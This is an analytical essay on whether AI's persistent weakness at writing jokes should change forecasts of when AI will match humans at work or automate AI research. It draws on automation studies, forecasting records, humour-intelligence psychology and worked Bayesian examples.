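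Humour can in principle strongly affect forecasts of when AI will outperform humans at every task, because AI can't reach that milestone until it has mastered the hardest skill. The probability of reaching it by any date therefore can't exceed the probability of mastering that skill by then. Someone who gives AI a 30% chance of matching top comedy writers by 2047 cannot consistently give it a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by then.

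Respondents don't seem to reason this way. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, full automation of every occupation should soon be possible. Yet the median forecasts for these two milestones in the AI Impacts survey are 69 years apart. The answers also changed sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the median for every task moved 13 years earlier and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. A respondent who names 2047 for every task may never have thought about comedy, so we can't infer from these surveys how long experts expect a humour gap to last.

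The table gives recent forecasts with the milestone for each, and shows whether a gap in humour alone could delay it.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Could humour alone delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | No |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Much the same | Less than 50% in 2027 | No |
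| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Yes |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | Yes |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 | Yes |

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2047 therefore arises because the two groups are forecasting different things. They also disagree about the speed of progress, but we can't tell by how much from the dates alone.

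### Forecasting job by job

Creative and social skills matter most in forecasts that start from occupations. The best-known is *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 Oxford working paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. They examined which American jobs computers could take over, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne used an official database that scores each occupation on the skills and conditions it involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of its 702 occupations as automatable or not, choosing ones they felt sure about. They didn't label the other 632 by hand because there were too many and the right label was often unclear.

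Frey and Osborne then chose nine characteristics they expected to make a job hard to automate. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others represented social intelligence. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented physical skill in cluttered surroundings.

A classifier learnt from the 70 labelled jobs how the nine scores, x, relate to the chance that a job is automatable:

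p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f(x))).

The function f can take many shapes but must be smooth, so jobs with similar scores get similar probabilities. A job whose scores resemble those of several jobs labelled "not automatable" gets a low p, even if nobody assessed it individually. Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to all 702 occupations and called those with p above 0.7 high-risk. Those occupations employed 47% of American workers.

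The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that computers could technically take over. It does not allow for costs, regulation or new jobs, though newspapers often presented it as a forecast of job losses.

The researchers assumed that creative and social skills were barriers to automation. They also judged which jobs computers could do, so the classifier could show only that the two sets of judgements agreed. The nine scores also describe jobs, not AI. If a laboratory released a very funny model tomorrow, comedy writing would still score high for originality and the classifier would still classify it as safe from automation. The forecast would change only if someone relabelled the 70 jobs.

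Frey and Osborne rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects at low risk of automation, and telemarketers and fashion models at high risk. They also thought a computer could in principle make a subtle joke if it had a large database of human jokes and a way to benchmark its own attempts.

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, reconsidered their barriers after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. They thought AI now had both the database of jokes and the benchmarking, but still lacked a deep understanding of humour. Their example was a scene that ChatGPT wrote for the sitcom *Seinfeld*, in which Jerry has to learn a sorting algorithm. When George says that even a monkey could learn it, Jerry replies that he's not a monkey, he's a comedian. That is recognisably a joke, but in the same script the audience also laughs when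 Elaine orders a chicken salad. The models in the Oogiri study made a similar mistake two years later, when they gave good marks to punchlines that belonged to another topic.

In 2013, Frey and Osborne considered social intelligence in general beyond automation. They later thought that AI might take over many social tasks that people do remotely, and that the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate. Amazon, for example, had human account managers for its biggest brands but used AI to negotiate smaller contracts. They still saw barriers to automating in-person meetings and long-term relationships, where trust matters and a machine that invents facts could do expensive damage.

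They also narrowed the range of creative work they considered hard for AI. They thought AI could recombine existing work, so it might write another Batman plot, though probably a dull one. They did not expect it to make conceptual leaps such as Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal presented as art. AI does best when developers know what to optimise for, and they asked what that would be for something entirely new. This is an early version of the feedback explanation for today's gaps.

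Some of the reappraisal has held up well. AI has since succeeded at persuading strangers by text but had trouble running a café for months, which fits its distinction between transactions and lasting relationships. Other parts have aged badly. Frey and Osborne suspected that language models were already near their limits, because training data was running short and it was unclear who would pay for much more computing power. They also wrote that GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant, wouldn't replace coders. Copilot didn't, but within about two and a half years coding agents were transforming the profession.

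They could reply that they had ruled out rapid progress only "in the absence of major breakthroughs", and reinforcement learning on checkable problems may be such a breakthrough. But if any surprising advance counts as one, the forecast can never be wrong, and it does little to help predict when a barrier will be overcome.

### McKinsey's revision

The consulting firm McKinsey divides about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 activities, such as discussing plans with colleagues, and estimates when technology could perform each one. These estimates depend on experts' forecasts of when AI will match the median person, and then the top quarter of people, in capabilities that include creativity and social and emotional reasoning. McKinsey then adds time for companies to build working products, for those products to become cheaper than labour, and for their use to spread. Unlike Frey and Osborne's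 method, McKinsey's includes a separate estimate of when AI will close each creative or social gap, and changing that date changes the forecast.

*The economic potential of generative AI*, a 2023 McKinsey report, moves the earliest date for AI to reach median human performance at understanding language from 2027, McKinsey's 2017 estimate, to 2023. The change was much larger for creative and social skills. According to Brent Orrell, a columnist in Deseret News, in 2023 McKinsey expected AI to reach the top quarter of human performance in creativity and in social and emotional reasoning 20 to 25 years earlier than it had forecast in 2017. That would put AI ahead of three-quarters of workers in these skills by the mid-2030s.

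McKinsey also raised its estimate of how much of the work of managing and developing staff technology could in theory automate, from 16% to 49%. Its middle scenario for automating half of all work activities moved forward by only eight years, from 2053 to 2045. This shift is much smaller than the one for creative and social skills, partly because slow adoption and the cost of new systems still hold automation back.

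A revision of 20 years or more, made only six years later, suggests that the original estimate was little better than a guess. The new dates may not be much better, because McKinsey attributes most of the increase in automation potential to AI's improved command of language, and nobody in 2023 had tested whether a fluent model could manage staff. We won't know for years whether the mid-2030s was a good estimate, but the 2023 revision may be too large for management and about right for writing.

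### Cotra's ten predictions

Cotra's predictions for 2026 are much easier to score than most timeline forecasts, which concern dates too far off to check. In January, she named two tasks that AI couldn't yet do in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She scored all ten predictions as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

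| Area | Task given about 80% | August | Task given about 20% | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top human player at the new game *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a fairly coherent plot | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
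| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a text game or visual novel to rival ones she admires | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

She judged AI to be well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in games and game design, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, she thought AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. At that pace, something she expected to take 12 months would take eight or nine.

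The error is modest, and the ten results alone are weak evidence for it. If her probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, four from the easier column and one from the harder. By mid-August it had done three of the easier ones, counting the visual novel, and arguably one of the harder ones. That is somewhat ahead of her forecast, but the difference could easily be chance.

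Cotra's scoring also relied heavily on two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT Sol, which sometimes disagreed. Fable rated it likely that AI had organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone reporting it. Sol rated this unlikely, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. Fable at first counted the four-minute film as done, but when Cotra asked the models for examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

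Poor writing affected the score on the harder mathematics task. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-verified proofs, and Cotra thought they had beaten her prediction in spirit. But several people told her that AI still couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper unaided. She noted that, because AI agents write so poorly, the task might still be undone at the end of the year.

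Of the ten, the wedding comes closest to a social task. It would take months of negotiation with caterers, photographers and other suppliers, as well as a seating chart that avoids conflict between guests. Cotra was confident that no AI had done it, because people would pay for such a service and she would have heard about it. She blamed AI's poor reliability and judgement, which probably also caused many of the café's troubles, and did not mention charm or tact.

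Cotra cautions that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Her list therefore probably overstates how fast AI is advancing at work in general. It doesn't include tasks like making an audience laugh or keeping a team's trust for a year as its manager. For the same reason, she did not automatically raise her January estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026.

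The predictions run until 31 December, so the August scores are provisional. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made the mathematics result even more lopsided.

### Do hard skills make lasting barriers?

Forecasters have often been wrong about which skills would resist automation. In 2013, Frey and Osborne judged software engineering and science to be safe because both require originality, but coding and mathematics have since become the areas where AI advances fastest. None of the nine job characteristics they used covered whether a computer could check the finished work, and this has mattered more than how original the work had to be. A list of the skills that are hard for AI today could omit something equally important.

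Broad labels such as "creativity" and "social intelligence" also covered many different tasks, some much harder for AI than others. AI could soon imitate an author's style or persuade a stranger by text, but it is still far from being able to plan a wedding. A forecaster who treated social skill as a single barrier to automation would have been wrong in 2013 to consider all of it safe, and the persuasion results don't show that all of it is now at risk.

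Barriers may look weaker than they are because those that fall get more attention than those that hold. In 2023 Frey and Osborne still thought that unstructured physical work, another of their original barriers, was relatively safe from automation. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Cotra overestimated almost every benchmark score for the end of 2025, though she underestimated AI companies' revenue. In August AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the speed in its *AI 2027* scenario.

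This record gives little reason to assume that a skill AI is bad at today will be safe from it for decades. It also doesn't show that AI will soon master every such skill, because past barriers fell at very different speeds and some remain. A forecast for a skill like comedy writing should give a wide range of dates, and narrow it only when someone tests whether a model trained for that skill can make people laugh.

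## Is humour a test of general intelligence?

A model's bad jokes matter to forecasts about anything other than comedy mainly if they reveal a more general weakness. Some researchers believed they did long before today's models existed. In *Witscript 2*, Toplyn (2023) notes that people often regard humour as "AI-complete", meaning that fully solving it would require a machine as generally intelligent as a person. *LaughBench*, a forum post from July 2026, turns this idea into an informal test of new models.

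### The LaughBench argument

The tester asks each model for novel jokes and checks whether they cause laughter more often than accidentally funny text does. No model had succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable occasionally made the tester smile, which the post describes as a spark of intelligence that was weaker in earlier models. When a reader asked which jokes, the tester couldn't remember. The result is one person's reaction to jokes they knew a machine had written, with no human jokes for comparison. It also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

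The argument behind the test has four premises:

- Professional comedians, whose careers depend on making people laugh, have well above average IQs.
- To get a laugh, a joker has to predict a false inference that the listener will make, and avoid making it too.
- A model can't produce a novel joke from memory, whereas remembering and recombining past problems goes a long way in mathematics and programming tests.
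- Laughter is hard to fake. People can persuade themselves that a mediocre poem or business idea is good, but they either laugh at a joke or they don't.

The post concludes that making people laugh is a robust sign of "real general intelligence". According to the post, good stories, competitive business ideas and useful AI research probably require the same intelligence but are harder to score.

### Are funny people more intelligent?

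Studies of famous American comedians in the 1970s support the first premise. They found average IQs of 138 for 55 men and 126 for 14 women. This shows that successful comedians tend to be intelligent, but not that intelligent people tend to be funny.

In *Humor ability reveals intelligence, predicts mating success, and is higher in males*, Greengross and Miller (2011) gave 400 students a vocabulary test, an abstract reasoning test and ten minutes to write captions for three cartoons. Six judges who knew nothing about the writers rated how funny the captions were. These ratings correlated at 0.38 with vocabulary scores and 0.25 with abstract reasoning scores.

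Single tests contain a lot of error, so these figures probably understate the link with general intelligence. In *Clever People*, Christensen, Silvia and colleagues (2018) gave 270 students a wider range of intelligence tests and three humour tasks, in which the students wrote captions, finished jokes and made up definitions for phrases such as "yoga bank". The estimated correlation between humour and general intelligence was 0.51, with a margin of error from 0.32 to 0.70.

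A correlation of 0.51 is large for psychology but allows many exceptions. If both abilities follow bell curves, someone more intelligent than 98% of people still has about a one-in-eight chance of being less funny than average.

In *Are more humorous children more intelligent?*, Arslan, Sak and Atesgoz (2021) report a much stronger link among 217 Turkish schoolchildren. Intelligence explained 68% of the variation in humour, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.82. However, half of each humour score measured how well a caption fitted its cartoon, which is partly a test of comprehension. Also, almost a quarter of the children came from a programme for gifted pupils, which widens the spread of intelligence and so raises the correlation.

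*Heritability of Humor Production Ability* (Greengross, Segal and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. It found no evidence that genes influenced how funny independent judges thought cartoon captions written by over a thousand twins were. Greengross was surprised, because genes influence most cognitive abilities. But a moderate link with intelligence would produce only a small genetic effect. If genes explain 60% of the variation in intelligence, and intelligence affects humour with a correlation of 0.5, genetic differences in intelligence would explain only 15% of the variation in humour (0.5² × 0.6). According to Cambrian News, the study couldn't rule out a small effect.

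People may also think wit and intelligence are more closely related than they are. In *Broadening Humor*, people's ratings of their own wit correlated at 0.48 with their ratings of their own verbal intelligence, but at only 0.19 with their scores on a verbal test.

### Do AI abilities go together in the same way?

People who are quick at mental arithmetic tend to do well on other intelligence tests, but a calculator's skill at arithmetic doesn't show that it is intelligent. Similarly, the human correlation between humour and intelligence may not apply to AI, which develops its skills in a very different way. To find out, researchers would need to compare many models on jokes and other tasks.

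Researchers have already looked for a general factor in AI models' scores on tasks other than humour. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If scores on the five tests were unrelated, this combination would capture around a fifth of the variation. It captured 90%, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human intelligence tests.

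Larger studies also find a strong common factor. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) finds one that explains about 66% of the variation across 591 models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a common factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models on ten benchmarks. An earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues instead found three separate factors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

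Skills can share a common factor without depending on each other. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations, because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose joke-writing and mathematics are unrelated among models of the same generation, but both improve steadily from one generation to the next. If three-quarters of the variation in each skill is between generations, their correlation across all models will be 0.75. The human studies mostly avoid this problem by comparing people of similar age.

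Krakauer analysed older and newer models separately, using four of the tests. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when laboratories began training models to reason at length. That could mean skill at searching for solutions is diverging from breadth of knowledge. But four models are far too few to show this, since unrelated scores would give around 60% on average. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports signs of a second factor, which combines being good at long, independent tasks with being bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

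None of Krakauer's five core tests requires a model to write a joke or deal with a person, so the 90% figure can't show whether humour shares the common factor. Adding a test labelled "creativity" might not help, because many such tests may measure ordinary problem-solving, as *AGC-Bench* (2026) points out.

There is some indirect evidence that humour tests general intelligence. *HumorBench* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues) tests whether models can explain cartoon captions, and training in scientific reasoning improves this skill, so explaining jokes probably has something in common with other reasoning. The best evidence on writing jokes is the HumorRank tournament, which GPT-5 won, but an LLM chose the winners and its choices may differ from people's. A better study would have people blindly rate jokes by several dozen models released within a few months of each other, and compare the ratings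 with the models' scores on other tests.

### What a joke requires

Christensen and colleagues quote a joke about someone's grandfather who died peacefully in his sleep, "but the kids on his bus were freaking out". The listener pictures a man in bed, then realises he was driving. *Witscript* (2023) describes a theory of humour that fits this joke well, in which a punchline seems not to make sense until the audience finds a reading that resolves it. People laugh only if they find this reading suddenly.

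LaughBench is therefore right that this kind of joke depends on a predictable false inference. But the joker doesn't need to know much about the listener, because almost everyone imagines the bed. Language models learn to predict what usually comes next in a text, so they should be good at anticipating such inferences. The harder part may be finding a second meaning that is surprising, fits the words and touches on something people care about. In the Oogiri study, models fell furthest behind the winning human answers in relatability.

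Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, don't settle how well models understand an audience. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that strong models score at or sometimes above the human average on standard tests. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) cautions that these scores may not reflect social ability in real interactions. Researchers can compare children's test scores with milestones in social development, but models have no such milestones.

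The premise about memory is weaker. A model can't recall a joke that nobody has told, but it can recall the parts and combine them, as people seem to do. After accounting for general intelligence, Christensen and colleagues found that skill at retrieving ideas from memory still predicted humour, while the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems did not. An old joke works just as well on someone who hasn't heard it, so a tester can't tell from laughter whether a joke is new and would have to search for earlier versions of every joke.

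Laughter is a very demanding standard, even if it is an honest reaction. Greengross and Miller's judges found most of the students' captions not funny at all, and even the funniest students wrote only a few moderately funny captions per cartoon. Many intelligent adults would fail LaughBench if they had to make a stranger laugh with a new joke on request. People also laugh at different things, as the disagreements among television comedy writers showed, so one tester's sense of humour may not be typical.

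### Are models funnier when nobody asks for a joke?

One reader of the post replied that models are funnier when they add a witty line to ordinary writing than when someone tells them to joke, which makes them "try too hard". Such lines had made this reader laugh out loud once and grin fairly often. Another reader said that people, too, are funnier when nobody has told them to joke.

It is plausible that models are funnier in conversation than when asked for a joke, because a conversation gives them shared details to joke about, while they tend to answer a bare request with stock jokes. If so, LaughBench underestimates what models can do. But a regular user may read thousands of lines that aren't funny and remember the one that was, so one laugh is weak evidence of how often models succeed. People may also be more easily amused by a passing remark than by an announced joke.

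Participants in the psychology experiments were also told to be funny, so asking models for jokes is a fair way to compare the two. To find out whether models are wittier than people in conversation, researchers would need a separate test in which strangers rate unprompted remarks from both without knowing which are which.

### Mathematics without jokes

The best evidence against using humour as a test of general intelligence is that models reached research-level mathematics while their jokes were still weak. By the summer of 2026, AI was solving research problems, but no model tested on LaughBench had made its tester laugh. Among people, it isn't surprising when a brilliant mathematician isn't funny. The same combination in models from several companies suggests that the two skills don't depend heavily on a shared ability, although the models aren't independent cases because the companies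 train them in similar ways.

LaughBench answers that mathematics relies more on memory and recombination than it seems to. This is partly true, because models can try many known ideas and use software to reject the failures, which they can't do with jokes.

But this answer makes a lack of general intelligence less important for forecasting. If search and recall are enough for research mathematics, they may also be enough for much of the other work that forecasters care about, and models could automate that work without becoming funny.

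The post also predicts that models too weak to make people laugh will struggle to write good stories or do useful AI research. The evidence so far is against this prediction. Experts preferred short fiction by a fine-tuned GPT-4o to short fiction by trained writers, and METR thought that AI had caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. People still outlined the stories and directed the research, so neither result shows that a model can do such work alone.

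### What a very funny AI would show

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *The first great joke told by AI might be the last one* (May 2025) that humour could be the "missing fire alarm" for AGI, a clear signal that it has arrived. At the time, he thought AI could explain jokes but couldn't write new ones as good as a stand-up comedian's. Miessler, who writes a technology newsletter, would similarly wonder whether AGI had arrived if an AI's stand-up routine made him laugh out loud.

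According to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*, the turning point for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came earlier, when an AI understood a joke. He still considers AI terrible at telling jokes but expects it to learn.

Yampolskiy claims that a truly funny AI would show that AGI is here. This is doubtful because a laboratory might be able to train a model to be funny and little else. Toplyn's program, Witscript, already specialises in writing jokes. People judged 46% of the replies by its 2023 version, Witscript 2, to be jokes, compared with 70% of human replies. Television writers have since found some of Witscript's jokes very funny, yet nobody would call it AGI. Yampolskiy could reasonably require an AI to match top comedians consistently, on any topic and with different audiences, which no program has done. But we don't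 know that only a generally intelligent system could meet that standard.

LaughBench infers weak intelligence from weak jokes, which works only if humour is necessary for general intelligence. Strict definitions of AGI do require humour, but failing to meet them for that reason doesn't show what else a model can do. Many people are intelligent without being funny, which conflicts with the claim that a mind needs humour to be generally intelligent.

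The evidence supports only a correlation between humour and general intelligence. That correlation is moderate in people and hasn't been measured in AI, so forecasters can't assume it is equally strong in AI.

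## How far should a persistent gap move a forecast?

If humour is even loosely linked to the abilities that AI research requires, a humour gap is some evidence about timelines. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In the odds form set out in University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the event is coming ÷ probability of the observation if it is not).

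The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a ratio far above or below 1 changes it a lot.

### A worked example

All the probabilities in this example are invented. A forecaster who has not yet considered jokes gives a 30% chance that automated AI research will arrive by a set date. They think that today's models would have a humour gap with probability 0.7 if automated research is coming by then, and 0.9 if it isn't. A 30% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 7, so once the forecaster learns of the gap,

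new odds = 3/7 × 0.7/0.9 = 1/3.

Odds of 1 to 3 are a 25% chance. The forecast falls by only five percentage points because a humour gap was likely either way.

The absence of a gap has its own likelihood ratio, just as a negative medical test does. Hunink, in *Bayes Theorem with Odds and LR's*, teaches this with patients who may have Lyme disease. Here the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so funny models would have raised the forecast to 56%. Before checking, the forecaster expects to find a gap with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.84. The average of the two possible forecasts is therefore

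0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 56.25% = 30%.

The forecasts someone might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by their probability, always average out to the forecast they started with. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Nesov, Ruby and colleagues) explains that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must therefore balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. So someone who would dismiss a very funny AI as irrelevant to timelines can't treat an unfunny one as a reason for longer timelines.

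A five-point drop can still mean a long delay. If the set date is five years away and the chance of arrival is the same every year, the forecast reaches 30% about 14 months later than before. For comparison, Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year in response to everything he learnt in the first half of 2026, from AI companies' revenue to the struggling café. Bad jokes should surely count for less than all of that, so 0.7 may be too low.

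### Choosing the probabilities

The arithmetic is easy, but the two probabilities are hard to choose. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that a forecaster has to understand each hypothesis well enough to imagine living in a world where it is true. Here, that means imagining a world in which automated AI research is only a few years away and asking how funny its models would be.

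How far a gap should move a forecast depends mainly on why AI jokes are weak. If the cause is poor feedback or a laboratory's priorities, the gap is not evidence about research, and its probability is 0.9 whether or not research is nearly automated. If jokes and research require the same missing ability, a gap should be rare when research is nearly automated, with a probability of perhaps 0.2. A forecaster who gives the first explanation a 70% chance and the second 30% would put the probability of a gap, if research is nearly automated, at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, close to the 0.7 in the example.

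*LaughBench* argues that comedy and useful AI research require the same intelligence. Someone who fully accepted this argument would use 0.2 itself, and the forecast would fall from 30% to about 9%. People who agree about Bayes' rule may therefore disagree about how much bad jokes matter because they disagree about why the jokes are bad.

These figures assume that the forecaster knows whether a gap exists. In practice, they have only a test result, which may be wrong because raters disagree about what is funny or because a model produces its worst jokes when simply asked for one. Suppose the test shows a gap 90% of the time when there is one and 40% of the time when there is none. In the strongly diagnostic case, the probability that the test shows a gap is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50 if automated research is coming, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 if it isn't. The forecast then falls to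 about 20% instead of 9%. The table applies the same error rates to the original example.

| Case | Probability of a reported gap if automated research is coming | If it is not | Forecast after a reported gap | Forecast after no reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, perfect test | 0.70 | 0.90 | 25% | 56% |
| Original example, noisy test | 0.75 | 0.85 | 27% | 42% |
| Strongly diagnostic gap, perfect test | 0.20 | 0.90 | 9% | 77% |
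| Strongly diagnostic gap, noisy test | 0.50 | 0.85 | 20% | 59% |

Before seeing a result, the forecaster can also work out how far it will move the forecast on average:

expected movement = 2 × prior × (1 − prior) × difference between the two probabilities.

In the original example, this comes to about 8 percentage points with a perfect test and 4 with a noisy one. Noise halves the figure because the noisy test shows a gap only 50 percentage points more often when there is one than when there isn't. Better tests of humour would therefore be useful, but even a perfect one would move this forecaster's estimate much less than a test of something closer to AI research would.

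*Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, used a similar idea to rank questions by how much their answers would inform forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely each answer was and how it would change their forecasts. The best question scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value of information. A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a human in conversation, scored 0.27%. The result concerns extinction rather than timelines, but it shows that forecasters can learn very little from a famous test of how human a machine seems.

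### Several gaps with one cause

AI also has trouble with literary prose and with running a café. If each of these gaps has the same probabilities as the humour gap, 0.7 and 0.9, it is tempting to apply the likelihood ratio three times:

new odds = 3/7 × (0.7/0.9)³ ≈ 0.20, or about 17%.

This is correct only if the gaps are independent, meaning that once we know whether automated research is coming, finding one gap doesn't make the others more likely. But poor feedback could easily cause all three. If a single cause produces either all of the gaps or none, the second and third add no information, and the forecast stays at 25%.

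Most real cases lie between these extremes. The forecaster should ask how likely each new gap is given the ones already counted. Suppose a model with a humour gap has a 0.9 probability of also having a prose gap if automated research is coming, and a 0.95 probability if it isn't. Learning of the prose gap then lowers the forecast from 25% to only 24%.

A gap with a separate cause adds more evidence. If the café's repeated orders were memory failures, they should have their own likelihood ratio, probably further from 1 than the one for humour.

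Repeated tests of one gap need the same care. The HumorRank and HumorGen studies both used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge, so any bias in its judgements of humour would affect both results.

### Updating twice on the same gap

The forecaster in the example had not considered jokes before. Most real forecasters have known for years that AI isn't very funny, and their forecasts may already allow for it. If so, reading another article about bad AI jokes shouldn't change their forecasts. A forecaster who applied the ratio of 0.7 to 0.9 after each of five such articles would go from 30% to 11% without learning anything new.

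It is news, however, if the gap survives into another generation of models. Suppose a gap that exists now has a 0.8 probability of lasting another year if automated research is coming, and 0.95 if it isn't. A forecaster at 25% should then move to about 22% when the year is over. (A forecast for a fixed date should also fall as time passes without the event, whether or not the jokes improve.)

People can make the same mistake with progress. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who tried a new model such as GPT-4, were impressed, and became much more worried about the risks of AI. He thinks this can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly, but if they had, they had little reason to become more worried.

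How much a forecaster should update therefore depends on what they expected. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi made only minor changes to his views in response, because he had already made the major ones. By his account, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so Greenblatt had reason to update much more than Zvi.

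### Forgetting the gaps that closed

People who look for weaknesses in today's models will always find some, but they may forget the weaknesses that have disappeared. Suppose someone listed five weaknesses two years ago, and each had a 0.3 probability of still being there today if automated research is coming, and 0.5 if it isn't. Two remain and three have gone. If we treat the five as independent and start again from 30%, counting only the two that remain would lower the forecast to 13%. But each weakness that has gone has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and including all three brings the forecast back to almost 30%.

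Gaps that have closed include basic chart-making, visual puzzles and the use of coding agents for serious programming. A forecaster who cites only jokes and cafés, where gaps persist, leaves out this contrary evidence.

The remedy is to choose the tasks in advance and score them all, as Cotra did with her ten predictions. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a broader check in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), comparing 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that most forecasts, including his own, had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. The leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, and someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done quite well.

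Todd's review suggests that forecasters in general have given today's weaknesses too much weight. But he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to include, so his review could also have a selection problem. It is also weak evidence about humour, since most measured AI progress has been in other skills.

### How far behind, and how fast is it moving?

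The size of the gap between AI and humans at a skill doesn't by itself tell us when AI will catch up. AI can be far below the human standard but improving quickly, or slightly below it and not improving.

Naam estimates that AI can complete tasks at OpenAI with 80% success only if they would take a person up to about 16 minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks put that limit 33 times higher. Closing the gap would take about five doublings of task length, which is 20 months if the length doubles every four months, or five years if it doubles once a year. Naam acknowledges that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings. His claim that real-world task length is growing more slowly than forecasters expect therefore matters more for timelines than the size of the gap.

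Raising the standard can also make AI look worse without changing how fast it improves. METR's time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%, but Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a strong criticism of the benchmark, notes that they improve at a similar rate. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* also gives the two curves the same general shape. If that continues, demanding more reliability would delay a milestone by a fixed number of doublings.

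The humour studies measure how far AI is behind but not how fast it is improving, so their results are compatible with the gap closing next year or in 2040.

The opposite mistake is to treat one big jump as a faster rate of progress. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, seemed to bring six months of progress in three. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible explanations. Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors, or have trained an unusually large model, which would bring progress forward once without making later progress faster. AI might also have been speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Todd thought a single data point should hardly change the estimated trend.

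In July Wiblin thought progress had returned to its earlier rate, but METR's November estimate also included unreleased models. According to Zvi, a one-off jump was still a reasonable reading of the public models, but not once the unreleased ones were included. The evidence for a faster rate came from a series of models and could not have come from Mythos alone.

### Impressive successes

Successes can be as misleading as gaps. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. But the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it wasn't clear whether progress had accelerated. In another METR test, models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that apparent improvements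 by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real but small gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

Human selection can affect successes too. In 2024 Toplyn and his program, Witscript, each spent three days writing jokes on eight news topics, and a comedian told the jokes to live audiences in North Hollywood. Toplyn and Amir found that the two sets of jokes drew equally long and loud laughter. But Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* (2025) explains that Toplyn had first picked the best jokes from both sets. The experiment shows that the program could write jokes as good as a professional's best, which is impressive, but not that it could pick out its best jokes. It should move a forecast less than the same result would if the program had chosen its own material.

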